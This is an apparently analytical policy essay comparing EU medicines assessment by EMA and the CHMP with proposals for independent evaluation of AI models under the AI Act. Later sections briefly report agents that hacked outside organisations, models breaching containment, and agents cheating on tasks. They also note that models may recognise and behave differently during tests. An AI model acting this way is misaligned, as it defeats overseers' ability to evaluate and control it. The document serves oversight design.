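As a partial remedy, the AI Office plans to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and their independence, including freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 discussion of the plan between the Office and experts from 19 organisations. The participants were positive overall but raised concerns, and they suggested criteria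 for scoring financial and management independence. A public score would make it harder to pass off a weak evaluator as a strong one, but the provider could still choose among those that pass.

The office is also looking at "embedded evaluation", in which outsiders work inside a company for an extended period, with much the same access as an employee to its internal models, systems, staff and documents. This could reveal what a short test misses, such as warning signs in the logs of a model used only inside the company. It also creates new risks to independence, because evaluators who spend a year among a company's engineers may come to share their views.

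The AI Office will hold a workshop on the idea in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* leaves many questions open, including how long evaluators should stay, who should grade them and when a provider may redact their findings. The office also wants views on rotating evaluators and cooling-off periods. EMA faces similar problems in choosing rapporteurs, but it has had decades to refine its rules.

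### One assessor or two for a capability trigger

The case for a second assessor depends on how the designers combine the two findings. Suppose again that each team has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous capability, and add a 5% chance that it reports one that is not there. If the teams' errors are unrelated, the results are:

| Arrangement | Danger missed | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One assessor | 20% | 5% |
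| Two assessors, one positive finding is enough | 4% | 9.75% |
| Two assessors, both must be positive | 36% | 0.25% |

With these figures, a rule that both assessors must agree before a halt would miss more dangers than a single assessor would. In the medicines procedure, the committee sees both reports and discusses why they differ before it asks the company anything, rather than applying a mechanical rule. An AI procedure could work the same way, provided someone has the authority to decide when the two teams still disagree.

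A sensible compromise would be to start with one assessor and add a second if the first result is close to the threshold or the developer disputes it. This would save scarce experts' time, much like EMA's use of single rapporteurs for simpler products. But no second assessor would check a clear negative result, which a poorly run test can produce. Models from the leading developers should probably have two assessors from the start.

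### Independent tests of the same model

Teams assessing a medicine read the same completed trials, but teams assessing an AI model would normally run their own tests. Suppose two institutes test Heron, the invented model from the previous section, on laboratory planning tasks, and it has a 10% chance of solving any task on a single try. The first institute allows one try per task and records a success rate of about 10%. The second allows ten independent tries, counts a task as solved if any try works, and records about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). With a trigger set at 50%, the institutes would reach opposite conclusions although neither had made a mistake.

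The trigger should therefore specify the number of tries, the tools available to the model and the scoring method. Both teams could run this common test separately, then each spend the remaining time looking for better ways to draw out the model's abilities. Differences on the common test would point to an error, while differences on the additional tests might show that one team had found something the other missed. The teams should write up their results before comparing them.

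The developer could still accidentally undermine the two teams' independence. A drug company can send the same dossier to two agencies at little risk, but an AI company will be reluctant to hand out copies of its most valuable model, and each copy increases the risk of theft. Both teams would probably have to test the model on the developer's computers. If the developer mistakenly gave them a weaker version, both would underestimate the model's capabilities. At least one team should be able to check which version it is testing and how the developer has configured it.

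### Assigning and paying the assessors

Developers should not choose who tests their models for a trigger. Medicines law leaves the choice to the committee's chair, and an international AI body could similarly choose from a list of approved institutes. It could do so as soon as a provider gave notice of a large training run, leaving time to assemble a team before the model exists.

The nationality of assessors would need more attention than it gets in medicines. EMA's rules on competing interests deal with individual experts, but a country may also have a lot to gain from its leading AI company. At least one of the two assessors should therefore come from a country without a major developer. Such a country may have fewer people able to do the work, but a multinational team with an independent lead could make up the shortage with specialists from elsewhere.

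Designers also have to decide whether to keep the same assessor for a developer's successive models. For generics with the same active substance, EMA tries to appoint the same rapporteur so that the assessments are consistent. An institute that had tested a developer's last three models would know its systems well and notice changes quickly, but it might be reluctant to admit that it had missed something in the earlier models. Keeping one of the two assessors and replacing the other each time would preserve some of the knowledge while bringing in a fresh view.

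A fee for each case would be a poor way to fund the institutes because findings on dangerous capabilities might be rare. An institute can't hire a team of virologists without knowing whether any cases will bring in fees next year. The medicines payments suggest that a public body could instead collect an annual charge from all developers above a certain size and pass it on to the institutes. No institute's income would then depend on a particular developer's goodwill or on the result of a test.

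### Could national AI institutes do the job?

Several governments have set up AI safety or security institutes that test advanced models. They are the closest equivalent to the national medicines agencies, and they have begun to work together. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a joint trial on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone could download. They found that small differences in method could affect the results, a problem Heron's two testers would also face.

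A larger exercise in 2025 examined AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The participants included institutes from Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, as well as the European Commission. They tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud, and how well the agents could carry out cyberattacks. The main purpose was to improve the testing methods rather than to judge the models. The exercises are good evidence that institutes can share tasks and learn from each other's mistakes, but much weaker evidence that two institutes would agree about a model whose developer stood to lose billions.

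Access to models is the larger obstacle. A drug company that withholds evidence risks a refusal, whereas the UK institute has tested unreleased models through voluntary agreements with their developers. A developer that expects an unwelcome finding can decline to renew the agreement or offer less access next time. An institute would therefore need a legal right to test models in order to act as a rapporteur for a trigger.

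Staffing differs widely between countries. The UK AI Security Institute is among the most experienced of these bodies, but a European scheme limited to member states would start without it because the UK has left the EU. EMA likewise had to carry on without the British medicines regulator.

The EU could try paired assessment without changing the AI Act. Under Article 92, the Commission could appoint experts from two national institutes, provided they met the Act's conditions on expertise and independence, and have each team evaluate the same model separately. The AI Office could then compare the two reports before relying on either.

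## The scientific committee's opinion

Once the national teams have finished their assessment, the CHMP must recommend granting or refusing authorisation for every application that the company has not withdrawn. The AI Act's scientific panel may warn the Commission about a model but does not have to, and the Commission can designate a model without consulting it.

### Members and votes

Under the 2004 regulation, each member state appoints one member and one alternate to the CHMP for a renewable three-year term. Members have equal votes, whether they come from Malta or Germany. The committee can co-opt up to five more people if it lacks expertise in a particular field, such as statistics.

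The committee usually reaches its opinions by consensus, according to EMA, after members have had several chances to comment on the assessment. If they still disagree, the majority view becomes the committee's opinion. The rules of procedure require an absolute majority of the members entitled to vote, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against.

EMA attaches any dissenting opinions, with the names of the members who hold them, to the committee's opinion. It also records them in the minutes and publishes them with the public assessment report. A health service deciding whether to pay for the medicine can therefore see, for example, that four members doubted the main trial.

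Naming dissenters can expose them to pressure. A member who votes against a new cancer drug may hear from its maker and from patients who were hoping for it. In an AI procedure, a member's own government might apply the pressure if the vote concerned that country's most valuable company. Anonymous votes would give members some protection, but outsiders could not see whether the committee had split along national lines.

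### What an opinion contains

Besides recommending whether to authorise a medicine, the committee specifies the conditions of use, agrees the wording of the information for doctors and patients, and lists any further data that the company must provide after authorisation. It can therefore respond to incomplete evidence by narrowing its recommendation. If a trial shows that a medicine helps adults who have already tried two other treatments, but included few newly diagnosed patients, the committee can recommend it only for the first group.

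An opinion on a dangerous AI capability could be just as specific. A finding that Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, "can help a novice make a pathogen" would leave out which tools it had, how many attempts the testers allowed and whether its safeguards were on. Suppose Heron is dangerous only when it can control laboratory equipment. An opinion that made this clear would let the authorities cut off that connection and leave the model in use for everything else.

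### Re-examination

A company that disagrees with an opinion has 15 days from receiving it to request a re-examination and state its grounds. The committee then appoints a different rapporteur and co-rapporteur, who consider only the points the company raised and only the data available when the committee adopted the first opinion. The company may also ask the committee to consult a scientific advisory group of outside specialists in the field. The committee adopts its final opinion within 60 active days, and this sometimes differs from the first.

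The ban on new evidence keeps the re-examination focused on whether the committee judged the original dossier correctly. Without it, a company could wait for the first opinion and save the results of another trial for the re-examination. But the re-examination is not fully independent. Although the new rapporteurs have no earlier report to defend, the same committee votes again, and most of its members have already taken a position.

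The AI Act has almost the opposite rule. A provider that wants the Commission to reconsider a designation must give reasons that have arisen since the last decision. A capability trigger would need both a review to correct mistakes in the original judgement, which the medicines rule is designed to provide, and a review to account for later changes, which the AI Act's rule is designed to provide.

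Its designers should probably not copy the ban on new evidence in full, though. Repeating a clinical trial takes years, but testers can often repeat an AI test within days. If Heron's developer claims that the assessors set up the model badly, rerunning the test is the quickest way to settle the matter. The rules could allow reruns but exclude new tests that the developer designed after seeing the result.

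### Experts with ties to industry

The outside specialists who advise the CHMP may also run trials for drug companies. Minutes from the European Medicines Agency (2025) show that the committee's June 2025 meeting began with declarations of interest from members, alternates and experts. Two companies whose applications failed have argued in court that the agency's checks on such interests were too weak.

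The Spanish company PharmaMar wanted to sell Aplidin, a treatment for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The European Medicines Agency's *Aplidin* page describes it as a medicine for adults who had already received at least three other treatments. The CHMP gave a negative opinion, and the Commission refused authorisation on 17 July 2018.

PharmaMar sued, and in October 2020 the General Court annulled the refusal. It found that the procedure left room for legitimate doubt about the experts' impartiality. Two of them worked for a university hospital that controlled a cell therapy centre. The centre met EMA's definition of a pharmaceutical company, so the court treated the whole hospital as one. EMA's rules in principle bar employees of pharmaceutical companies from taking part in the agency's work.

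Germany and Estonia appealed, and in June 2023 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, overturned the ruling and sent the case back to the General Court. The court explained in a press release that a university hospital devotes itself to care, education and research and does not market medicines (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023). Excluding everyone who worked at one could leave EMA short of experts, especially on rare diseases and advanced therapies.

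According to Lexis+, the other company, D&A Pharma, applied in 2018 for a conditional authorisation for Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence. The CHMP was concerned about the design and analysis of the company's studies. It found the data insufficient to show that the medicine worked, according to the NHS's *European CHMP confirms recommendation to refuse marketing authorisation for sodium oxybate (Hopveus)*.

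D&A Pharma requested a re-examination, proposed changing the medicine's approved uses and asked for the advisory group on psychiatry to meet. The committee's second opinion was also negative, and the Commission refused authorisation in July 2020. According to the law firm Walder Wyss' *European Court of Justice, Decision C-291/22 P of 14 March 2024* (2024), the company then alleged that experts had conflicts of interest and that the procedure had breached its right to contest the case against it. The General Court dismissed the action, but the Court of Justice set that judgment aside.

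The Court of Justice also annulled the refusal. It held that an overlap between an expert's roles can be enough to compromise the committee's impartiality, whatever the expert did, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2024) explains. The same applies if the conflicted person sits on an expert group that the committee consults. A company therefore does not have to prove bias, which would be very hard because it cannot know why an expert took a particular view.

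The two judgments can be reconciled because they concern different interests. In the Aplidin case the Court of Justice considered the experts' employer, and in the Hopveus case it considered an expert's own work on a potentially rival product. A cancer specialist can advise EMA even if her hospital owns a cell therapy centre, but she should not do so while running a trial of a competing drug.

That second problem soon arose with Aplidin too. In July 2024, four months after the Hopveus judgment, the Commission revoked its refusal of Aplidin. It had found that an expert in the advisory group was involved in developing a rival product, according to The Pharma Letter's *Aplidin to be re-evaluated by the EMA* (2024). MedPath reported that the expert was chief investigator of a trial at the biotech company XNK Therapeutics. The General Court then closed the case because there was nothing left to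 decide, and ordered the Commission to pay PharmaMar's costs.

The European Medicines Agency had to evaluate the medicine again. Its *Withdrawal of application for the marketing authorisation of Aplidin (plitidepsin)* (2025) records that PharmaMar withdrew the application on 23 July 2025, during a re-examination. Companies request a re-examination when they disagree with an opinion, so the committee had presumably given Aplidin another negative one. PharmaMar had won its point about the experts, but seven years after the first refusal it still could not sell the medicine in the EU.

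The Hopveus judgment removed the refusal but did not authorise the medicine. In June 2025 EMA began a separate review of sodium oxybate, the active substance in Hopveus, for alcohol dependence. France requested the review, according to the agency's *Start of union reviews* (2025). It covers products that national authorities have authorised, so it does not decide what happens to Hopveus.

The judgment also delayed the Alzheimer's drug Leqembi, which was not part of the dispute. EMA's advisory group on neurology had met to discuss the drug on 11 March 2024, three days before the ruling. EMA annulled the group's advice because of possible conflicts of interest, according to Citeline's *Leqembi’s EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations*.

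A strict rule on experts' interests is hardest to apply where experts are scarce. Lexis+ expects difficulties for rare diseases, because most of the few qualified specialists also work for industry. Testing advanced AI models could pose the same problem, since some of the best testers learned the job at AI companies. But a lax rule is risky too. The refusal of Hopveus stood for more than three and a half years before the court annulled it. If a halt on an AI model were annulled after that long, the developer would be left with an obsolete product and a large claim for damages. An AI procedure should therefore require the experts' interests to be published before testing starts and the developer to raise any objection then.

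### From five committees to two

The pharmaceutical reform will keep only two of EMA's five committees for human medicines, the CHMP and the safety committee (PRAC). It will abolish the committees for orphan medicines, children's medicines and advanced therapies.

A gene therapy for a rare childhood disease can involve all five committees today. The European Medicines Agency argues in *EMA welcomes political agreement on new EU pharmaceutical legislation* that the reform's simpler structure will help to shorten assessments and free scientists to advise developers before they apply.

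The two remaining committees will have more members representing patients and healthcare professionals. At present the CHMP consists of national and co-opted members, and it hears from patients and doctors mainly by consulting them. Under the reform, the Commission will appoint patients and doctors as members, according to the European Commission's *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026). Patients may disagree with regulators about how much risk is worth taking for a few more months of life. They may also know that a side effect that looks minor in a table makes it impossible to hold a job.

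The new structure could lose specialist expertise. For an advanced therapy, the rapporteurs now come from the committee of specialists in that field, and each works with a coordinator from the CHMP. Once that committee is gone, some of its knowledge will have to reach the CHMP as advice, which a general committee might overlook or fail to request. EMA says the best available expertise will support the two committees, and the Commission plans to involve specialists in decisions on orphan status through working parties. It is not yet clear how well this will work.

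The reform may also make the rules on experts' interests more important. The conflicts of interest that undid the refusal of Aplidin and delayed Leqembi arose in advisory groups. If the CHMP relies more on outside specialists, EMA will have more experts' interests to check.

### How the Commission chose the AI panel

The AI Act's scientific panel has up to 60 members, whom the European Commission appoints for renewable two-year terms. The detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). If enough qualified people apply, the panel must include between one and three nationals of each country in the European Economic Area, and at least four-fifths of its members must come from the area.

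More than 1,000 people applied for the first panel, according to the University of Hamburg (2026), where one of those selected works. The European Commission's published list includes 49 nationals of the European Economic Area and 11 people from elsewhere, among them two Americans and one Chinese national. Most members work in academia. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair.

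Throughout their term, the panel's experts may not work for any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with a provider that could affect their independence. They must publicly declare other relevant interests, including those of close family members. The rules do not exclude former employees of AI companies, which helps keep the panel technically strong.

Some cases remain unclear, such as when a member's institute takes money from a developer but the member has no contract with that developer. Under the reasoning in the Aplidin judgment, the institute's ties might not disqualify all its staff, but the Hopveus judgment suggests that a member with a personal role in the funded project should stand aside. Both cases concerned medicines, so a court might treat the panel differently.

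The panel is less independent of the Commission than the CHMP. Twenty-seven governments appoint the national members of the CHMP, so no single government controls the committee. The Commission alone chooses the panel's members and decides whether to renew their terms. The AI Office helps run the panel's secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. An expert who hopes for a second term might hesitate to support an alert that implied the office had missed something.

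### What it takes to issue an alert

The panel can send a qualified alert on a low standard of proof. It needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The European Commission's *Article 90* requires the alert to give a contact point for the provider, describe the relevant facts, explain the panel's reasons and include anything else the panel considers relevant.

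The number of votes is a bigger obstacle. With 60 members, the panel needs the following support for different steps:

| Step | Members needed | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a hearing with outside parties | 3 | The chair may have the secretariat organise one |
| Ask the Commission to demand information from a provider | 20 | The AI Office decides whether the demand is necessary and proportionate |
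| Issue a qualified alert | 31 | The AI Office decides whether to act |

An alert needs the support of a majority of all members, so absent members in effect count against it. If 25 members think a model is dangerous and the other 35 are unsure or absent, the panel cannot send an alert, and the implementing regulation does not require anyone to publish the 25 members' concerns. In the CHMP, members who lose a vote can at least put their names and reasons on the public record.

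Members may also have to vote on evidence they cannot see. When the Commission obtains confidential information at the panel's request, only the rapporteur and the contributors for that task, normally three people in all, can see it. The other 57 would have to rely on their colleagues' account. The restriction protects trade secrets, but it may make cautious members reluctant to support an alert against a large company.

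The panel also has little financial reason to look for problems. The Commission pays experts for work as rapporteurs or contributors when the AI Office requests it. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but without pay. Busy academics may do this for a model that frightens them, but they are unlikely to check every new release.

The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use the Commission's powers to demand information, evaluate the model or request restrictions. If it asks the panel for more details, the alert is not complete until they arrive. The office must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it acts. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert. The European Commission's regulation requires the office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information, but not when it closes an alert.

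An alert can also lead the Commission to designate the model (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026), but the two-week deadline does not apply to that decision.

Because the panel need not examine every model, outsiders cannot tell whether the lack of an alert about Heron means that the members found nothing worrying, voted narrowly against an alert or never looked at the model. For a capability trigger, it would be safer to require a published opinion on every model above a certain size, even if the answer were usually "not yet". The number of opinions should be manageable, though a part-time panel would need more staff.

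### The panel's first six months

The European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Until then the Commission could designate a model on its own initiative, but it had no panel to send it an alert.

On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Commissioner Virkkunen about incidents in which companies had lost control of their models. It also discussed whether models were becoming harder to monitor and the prospect of AI systems improving themselves. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations.

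It was unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. One likely reason is that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research before putting them on the market. The panel's alerts concern general-purpose models, so this exclusion could prevent the panel from formally warning about a model that is dangerous before release.

After the special meeting, the panel contributed questions to the information requests the AI Office sent to the two companies. The Commission asked about every case in which a model had breached containment and whether the EU was affected. It also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their safety and security practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission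 asked about reports that new models were technically harder to monitor.

The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. The AI Office reported on its first enforcement actions, and the members discussed the scope of their early work on model evaluations, cyber risks, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

By early December 2026, no qualified alert was publicly known. The panel could have sent one confidentially, because the rules on publishing its opinions and recommendations do not expressly mention alerts and allow exceptions for trade secrets. It may also have seen little need for one, since the Commission was already questioning both companies. So far, the panel's best-documented contribution resembles an earlier stage of the medicines procedure, in which committee members help write the list of questions for the company.

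## How consistent the scientific judgements are

When the CHMP refuses a medicine, the company may suspect that other experts would have approved it. One can check the opinion against the committee's opinions on similar medicines, other regulators' decisions, or what doctors learn about the medicine years later. These comparisons can give different results. For example, a committee that approved everything would treat all applicants alike but still be wrong about many medicines.

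### Refusals and reversals

EMA publishes running totals of the CHMP's opinions. EMA's *Monthly statistics report* (2022), together with the 2025 edition and the 2026 edition, gives these figures for January 2018 to June 2026:

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| First opinions | 804 |
| Negative first opinions | 48 |
| Applications withdrawn before an opinion | 99 |
| Re-examinations requested | 38 |
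| Negative opinions reversed | 9 |

Only 6% of first opinions were negative. Counting applications that companies withdrew before an opinion as failures raises the failure rate to about 16%. These figures include generics, whose makers have less to prove, so new medicines probably fail more often.

The nine reversals amount to 19% of the negative opinions, or 24% of the re-examinations. Because a re-examination excludes new data, a reversal means the committee judged the same evidence differently or accepted a narrower use for the medicine. The committee reversed its opinion on the Alzheimer's drug Leqembi in 2024. According to EMA, it did the same in January 2026 for Rezurock, a treatment for a condition in which donor cells attack the patient's organs.

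Only disappointed companies ask for a re-examination, so the figures show how often negative opinions are reversed, but not how often positive ones would be. A capability trigger with the same appeal rule would have the same problem, because developers would contest findings that their models were dangerous and let mistaken findings of safety stand.

The reasons for refusal have stayed much the same for years. *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals* (Pennings, Boruah and Zwiers, 2026) covers 47 full applications that failed between 2021 and 2025. The CHMP had clinical objections to all 16 medicines it refused, questioning the evidence of efficacy in 13 cases and the study design in 13. Some companies had run a trial without a control group where a randomised trial was feasible. Others had measured a substitute for the outcome that matters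 to patients, without showing that the two were correlated. Doubts about efficacy were also a reason for all 11 refusals of cancer medicines between 2010 and 2019, according to *A Decade of Marketing Authorization Applications of Anticancer Drugs*.

A stable list of objections doesn't prove that the committee treats like cases alike. Checking this would mean finding approved medicines with the same weaknesses and asking why they passed. Such medicines exist, as *The challenges of access to innovative medicines with limited evidence* reports that the main trials had no comparison group for 12% of the cancer uses that EMA approved between 2009 and 2013. There may have been good reasons to approve them, since a randomised trial is hard to run in a very rare cancer, but a study of failed applications can't show whether there were.

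Companies can predict the committee's view to some degree. Pennings and colleagues cite research by Regnström and others, which found that companies were more likely to win approval if they had followed the CHMP's advice on designing their main trial. Those companies may also have been more careful in general.

The committee publishes its dissents, but nobody seems to have counted them systematically. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* lists 155 disagreements over new drugs at the FDA, EMA's American counterpart, from 2011 to 2015. Only 18 were between reviewers in the same discipline. People with the same training may read data alike and differ mainly over how to weigh one kind of concern against another. But a review team contains more pairs of people from different disciplines than from the same one, so some of this pattern would be expected anyway.

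Outside the centralised procedure, national regulators in Europe sometimes disagree about the same dossier. *An analysis of marketing authorisation applications* covers 377 such disputes. The countries settled 272 among themselves, and the other 105 went to the CHMP, which backed 68 of the medicines and rejected 37.

### Agreement with the FDA

Kashoki and other officials from EMA and the FDA compared the two agencies' decisions on 107 applications for new medicines between 2014 and 2016. *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval* (Brennan, 2019) reports that they found agreement in more than 90% of cases. The FDA initially declined eight medicines that EMA approved, and EMA initially declined one that the FDA approved, the cancer drug Ninlaro.

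After resubmissions and re-examinations, EMA's and the FDA's final decisions differed on only two of the 107 applications. EMA approved corifollitropin alfa, a fertility drug, and ataluren, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, but the FDA approved neither.

When EMA and the FDA differed on approval, the type of approval or the approved use, the most common reason was that they drew different conclusions about efficacy, according to EMA. The second most common was that they had received different clinical data. Companies more often applied to the FDA first, so EMA sometimes saw additional trials or longer follow-up. Much of the initial disagreement was due to this timing, because when the FDA approved a medicine on the second attempt, the company had usually sent it the same extra data that EMA had received during its first review.

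Some later disagreements were more fundamental. In 2018 and 2019, the CHMP gave negative opinions on three medicines that the FDA had already approved. One was glutamine for sickle cell disease, which causes painful crises. The FDA relied on a trial in which patients who took glutamine had fewer hospital visits for these crises on average. The CHMP judged that the main study did not show a reduction in crises or hospital visits.

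But raw counts can exaggerate disagreement. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* (Ding, Hopkins and Martin, 2026) identified 271 American approvals for rare diseases between 2011 and 2023 that had no matching EU authorisation by the end of that period. The EMA had refused only nine of them. In most of the other cases, the company had apparently never applied in Europe for that use, perhaps because it expected too little revenue.

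The agencies agree much less often when the evidence is immature. Both run schemes that give promising medicines extra support during development, and they choose the medicines on early results. *Considering Global Development?* examined 176 medicines whose developers had applied to both agencies. The agencies agreed on 112 (64%). The researchers looked more closely at 58 disagreements and found that the companies had submitted different data in only seven.

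The agencies also disagreed about cancer drugs when data were limited. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* compared their decisions on 21 uses that at least one agency had approved through a special route for medicines with incomplete evidence. The EMA did not approve four of them, and the FDA did not approve one. Only four went through the special route at both agencies.

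Regulators can reach the same decision but analyse the evidence differently. In 19 of 28 cancer approvals where EMA followed the FDA, it relied on the same main trials but differed on at least one part of the analysis, according to *FDA first to global follow-on*.

### Why agreement is weak proof of correctness

Two regulators that approve most applications will often agree, whatever they base their decisions on. Between 2015 and 2020 the FDA approved 82% of applications for new active substances outside rare diseases, and EMA approved 89%, according to the National Academies' *FDA and EMA Collaboration* (2024). If both had picked medicines at random at those rates, they would still have agreed about 75% of the time:

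0.82 × 0.89 + 0.18 × 0.11 ≈ 0.75

Agreement above 90% is better than that, but less impressive than it looks. In the schemes for promising medicines, the two agencies between them granted about half of the requests, so random choices would have produced agreement at most about half the time. They actually agreed 64% of the time, which is only modestly higher.

The larger problem is that both agencies usually read the same company's account of the same trials, so they can agree and both be wrong. If 10 out of 100 medicines look effective only because of a flaw that nobody can detect from the dossier, both agencies will wrongly approve all ten.

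The agencies also have joint working groups on subjects such as cancer, rare diseases and statistics, and they sometimes advise a company together before it runs its trials. EMA stresses that each agency evaluates applications independently and that the groups do not make joint decisions. Their members may still come to share assumptions about what good evidence looks like. Shared assumptions help companies, which can plan one trial for both markets, but they make agreement between the agencies weaker evidence that their judgements are right.

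The same would be true of two AI institutes that both relied on a developer's own test results. Their agreement would mean more if each had tested the model itself.

### What became of early approvals

Conditional authorisations offer a harsher test, because the company has to supply the missing data later.

The record looked reassuring for the first decade. The EU granted 30 conditional authorisations between 2006 and 2016 and did not revoke or suspend any of them, according to PharmTech's *Conditional Marketing Authorization Has Positive Impact in Europe*. The EU has since revoked at least one authorisation, that of Ocaliva, a treatment for a chronic liver disease, as reported in Pink Sheet's *US FDA Offers Faster Route To Market Than EMA*.

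A medicine can keep its authorisation for years without anyone showing that it helps patients much. *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* followed 26 cancer medicines, of which 10 had moved to a standard authorisation by the end of the study. The other 16 authorisations were not necessarily mistakes, since some companies may still have been collecting data. Of the 18 medicines with a score on the European Society for Medical Oncology's scale of clinical benefit, only three showed a substantial benefit.

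Older cancer medicines show a similar pattern. Between 2009 and 2013, EMA approved 44 cancer uses without evidence that patients lived longer. Later data showed longer survival for only three of them, according to *The challenges of access to innovative medicines with limited evidence*. For about half of all cancer uses approved in that period, the benefit was still uncertain after a typical follow-up of more than five years. The committee may still have been right to approve them, because a drug can relieve symptoms without prolonging life.

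Sometimes the later evidence is clear. EMA approved olaratumab for soft tissue sarcoma, a rare cancer, on early data, then recommended withdrawing it after a larger trial found that it did not prolong survival, according to *Trends in orphan medicinal products approvals in the European Union between 2010–2022*. Ataluren stayed on the market longer. Later trials failed to show that it worked, but it was still on sale in 2023 for more than €200,000 a year. In 2025, the Commission declined to renew its authorisation.

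Of 192 medicines for rare diseases that the EU approved between 2010 and 2022, only six had lost their authorisation by the end of 2023, and the companies gave commercial reasons for five of those. The low number could mean that the committee is usually right, or that regulators find it hard to take a medicine away from patients who have come to rely on it.

Mistaken refusals are even harder to find. If the CHMP turns down a medicine that works, the company may abandon it, and then nobody collects the data that would expose the error. A trigger that halts AI models would have a similar problem. Users might discover the danger of a model that assessors wrongly cleared, but evidence that a wrongly halted model was harmless might never appear.

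### Shared standards for medicines

Before a trial begins, the company has to choose its endpoint, the outcome by which it will judge the treatment. For a cancer drug this might be survival, and for glutamine it was the number of crises. Because the endpoint is fixed in advance, assessors who disagree about the result are at least judging the same quantity. Good clinical practice, an international standard for running trials, also limits how much the data can depend on who collected them. Assessors raised breaches of it as major objections in 5 of the 31 withdrawn applications that Pennings and colleagues studied.

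Written guidance covers many of the harder cases. American law requires substantial evidence of effectiveness, which generally means two adequate and well-controlled studies, though one can be enough with confirmatory evidence. EMA has published documents on trials in small populations, trials without a control group and applications that rest on a single main trial. EMA received 647 requests for scientific advice in 2025.

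Published assessment reports let outsiders check the reasoning. Kashoki and colleagues took most of their information from such reports. Without the reports, they could have counted disagreements but not explained most of them. The reports also give assessors a record of earlier cases to follow or depart from.

### How much of this exists for AI

AI developers publish long reports on their models' risks, but there is no agreed form for them. Anthropic's August 2026 report has 186 pages and covers three threats: misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report, Anthropic set out a formal model for misalignment but treated the other two threats less formally. Another company could choose different threats and tests, and an assessor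 would then have trouble comparing the two reports.

A good endpoint is also harder to find for AI than for medicines. The outcome that matters might be whether a novice can make a pathogen with a model's help. Nobody can ethically test that directly, so testers use substitutes such as written questions or harmless laboratory tasks. The CHMP distrusts substitutes that companies have not linked to real outcomes, and many capability tests would have difficulty meeting that standard.

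The scores themselves depend on the test conditions. As the Heron example showed, allowing more tries can raise a score sharply. Better prompts, more computing power and extra tools can also raise it, so a low score may reflect the testers' lack of effort. Medicines assessors face a milder version of this problem when a company chooses too low a dose.

Testers also have to decide what counts as success. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026) reports that when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied AI agents at four companies, 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating. If an agent had a 50% success rate with that share of cheating, its rate would fall to 42% once testers excluded those successes. It would then miss a trigger set at 45% that it would have reached if they had been counted.

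Medicines assessors do not have to deal with a product that recognises when it is being tested. Some AI models have written during safety tests that they were probably being tested. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, several institutes could get the same reassuring result, and their agreement would prove very little. Testers can make their tasks more realistic and look for signs of recognition in a model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there.

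### The dispute over Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of hacking tests and had not caused a catastrophe.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, distinguished finding flaws in software from writing code that exploits them, which the public argument had often conflated. Mythos's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend and well beyond that of GPT-5.5, but its advantage in finding them was unclear. Reported flaws had jumped after Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations, but spending on the search had surged too, so Epoch AI could not tell how much of the increase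 came from the model.

This is much like a trial without a control group. If patients receive a new drug and better nursing at the same time, their recovery does not show which one helped. A fairer test would give an older model the same budget and the same software to search.

The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested the model. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. But the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn reported for the news site Digit. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had warned about the model soon after its announcement, later put himself at "50/50" on whether people had overstated its abilities (*Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

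The experts disagreed less than the headlines suggested, because they were partly answering different questions. A trigger based on "dangerous hacking ability" would probably have caused the same confusion. A trigger based on the ability to exploit a specified set of flaws within a fixed budget would have been easier to apply but would have covered less of the danger.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

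METR has come closer to the role of a medicines assessor. Its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material for the review, which found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. An updated review, which took into account the changes METR expected Anthropic to make, reached the same verdict.

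For an earlier review of sabotage risks, METR drew partly on its own measurements of Opus 4.6, including the length of the software tasks the model could complete. An assessor with its own results is less likely to share a developer's mistakes than one that can only read the file.

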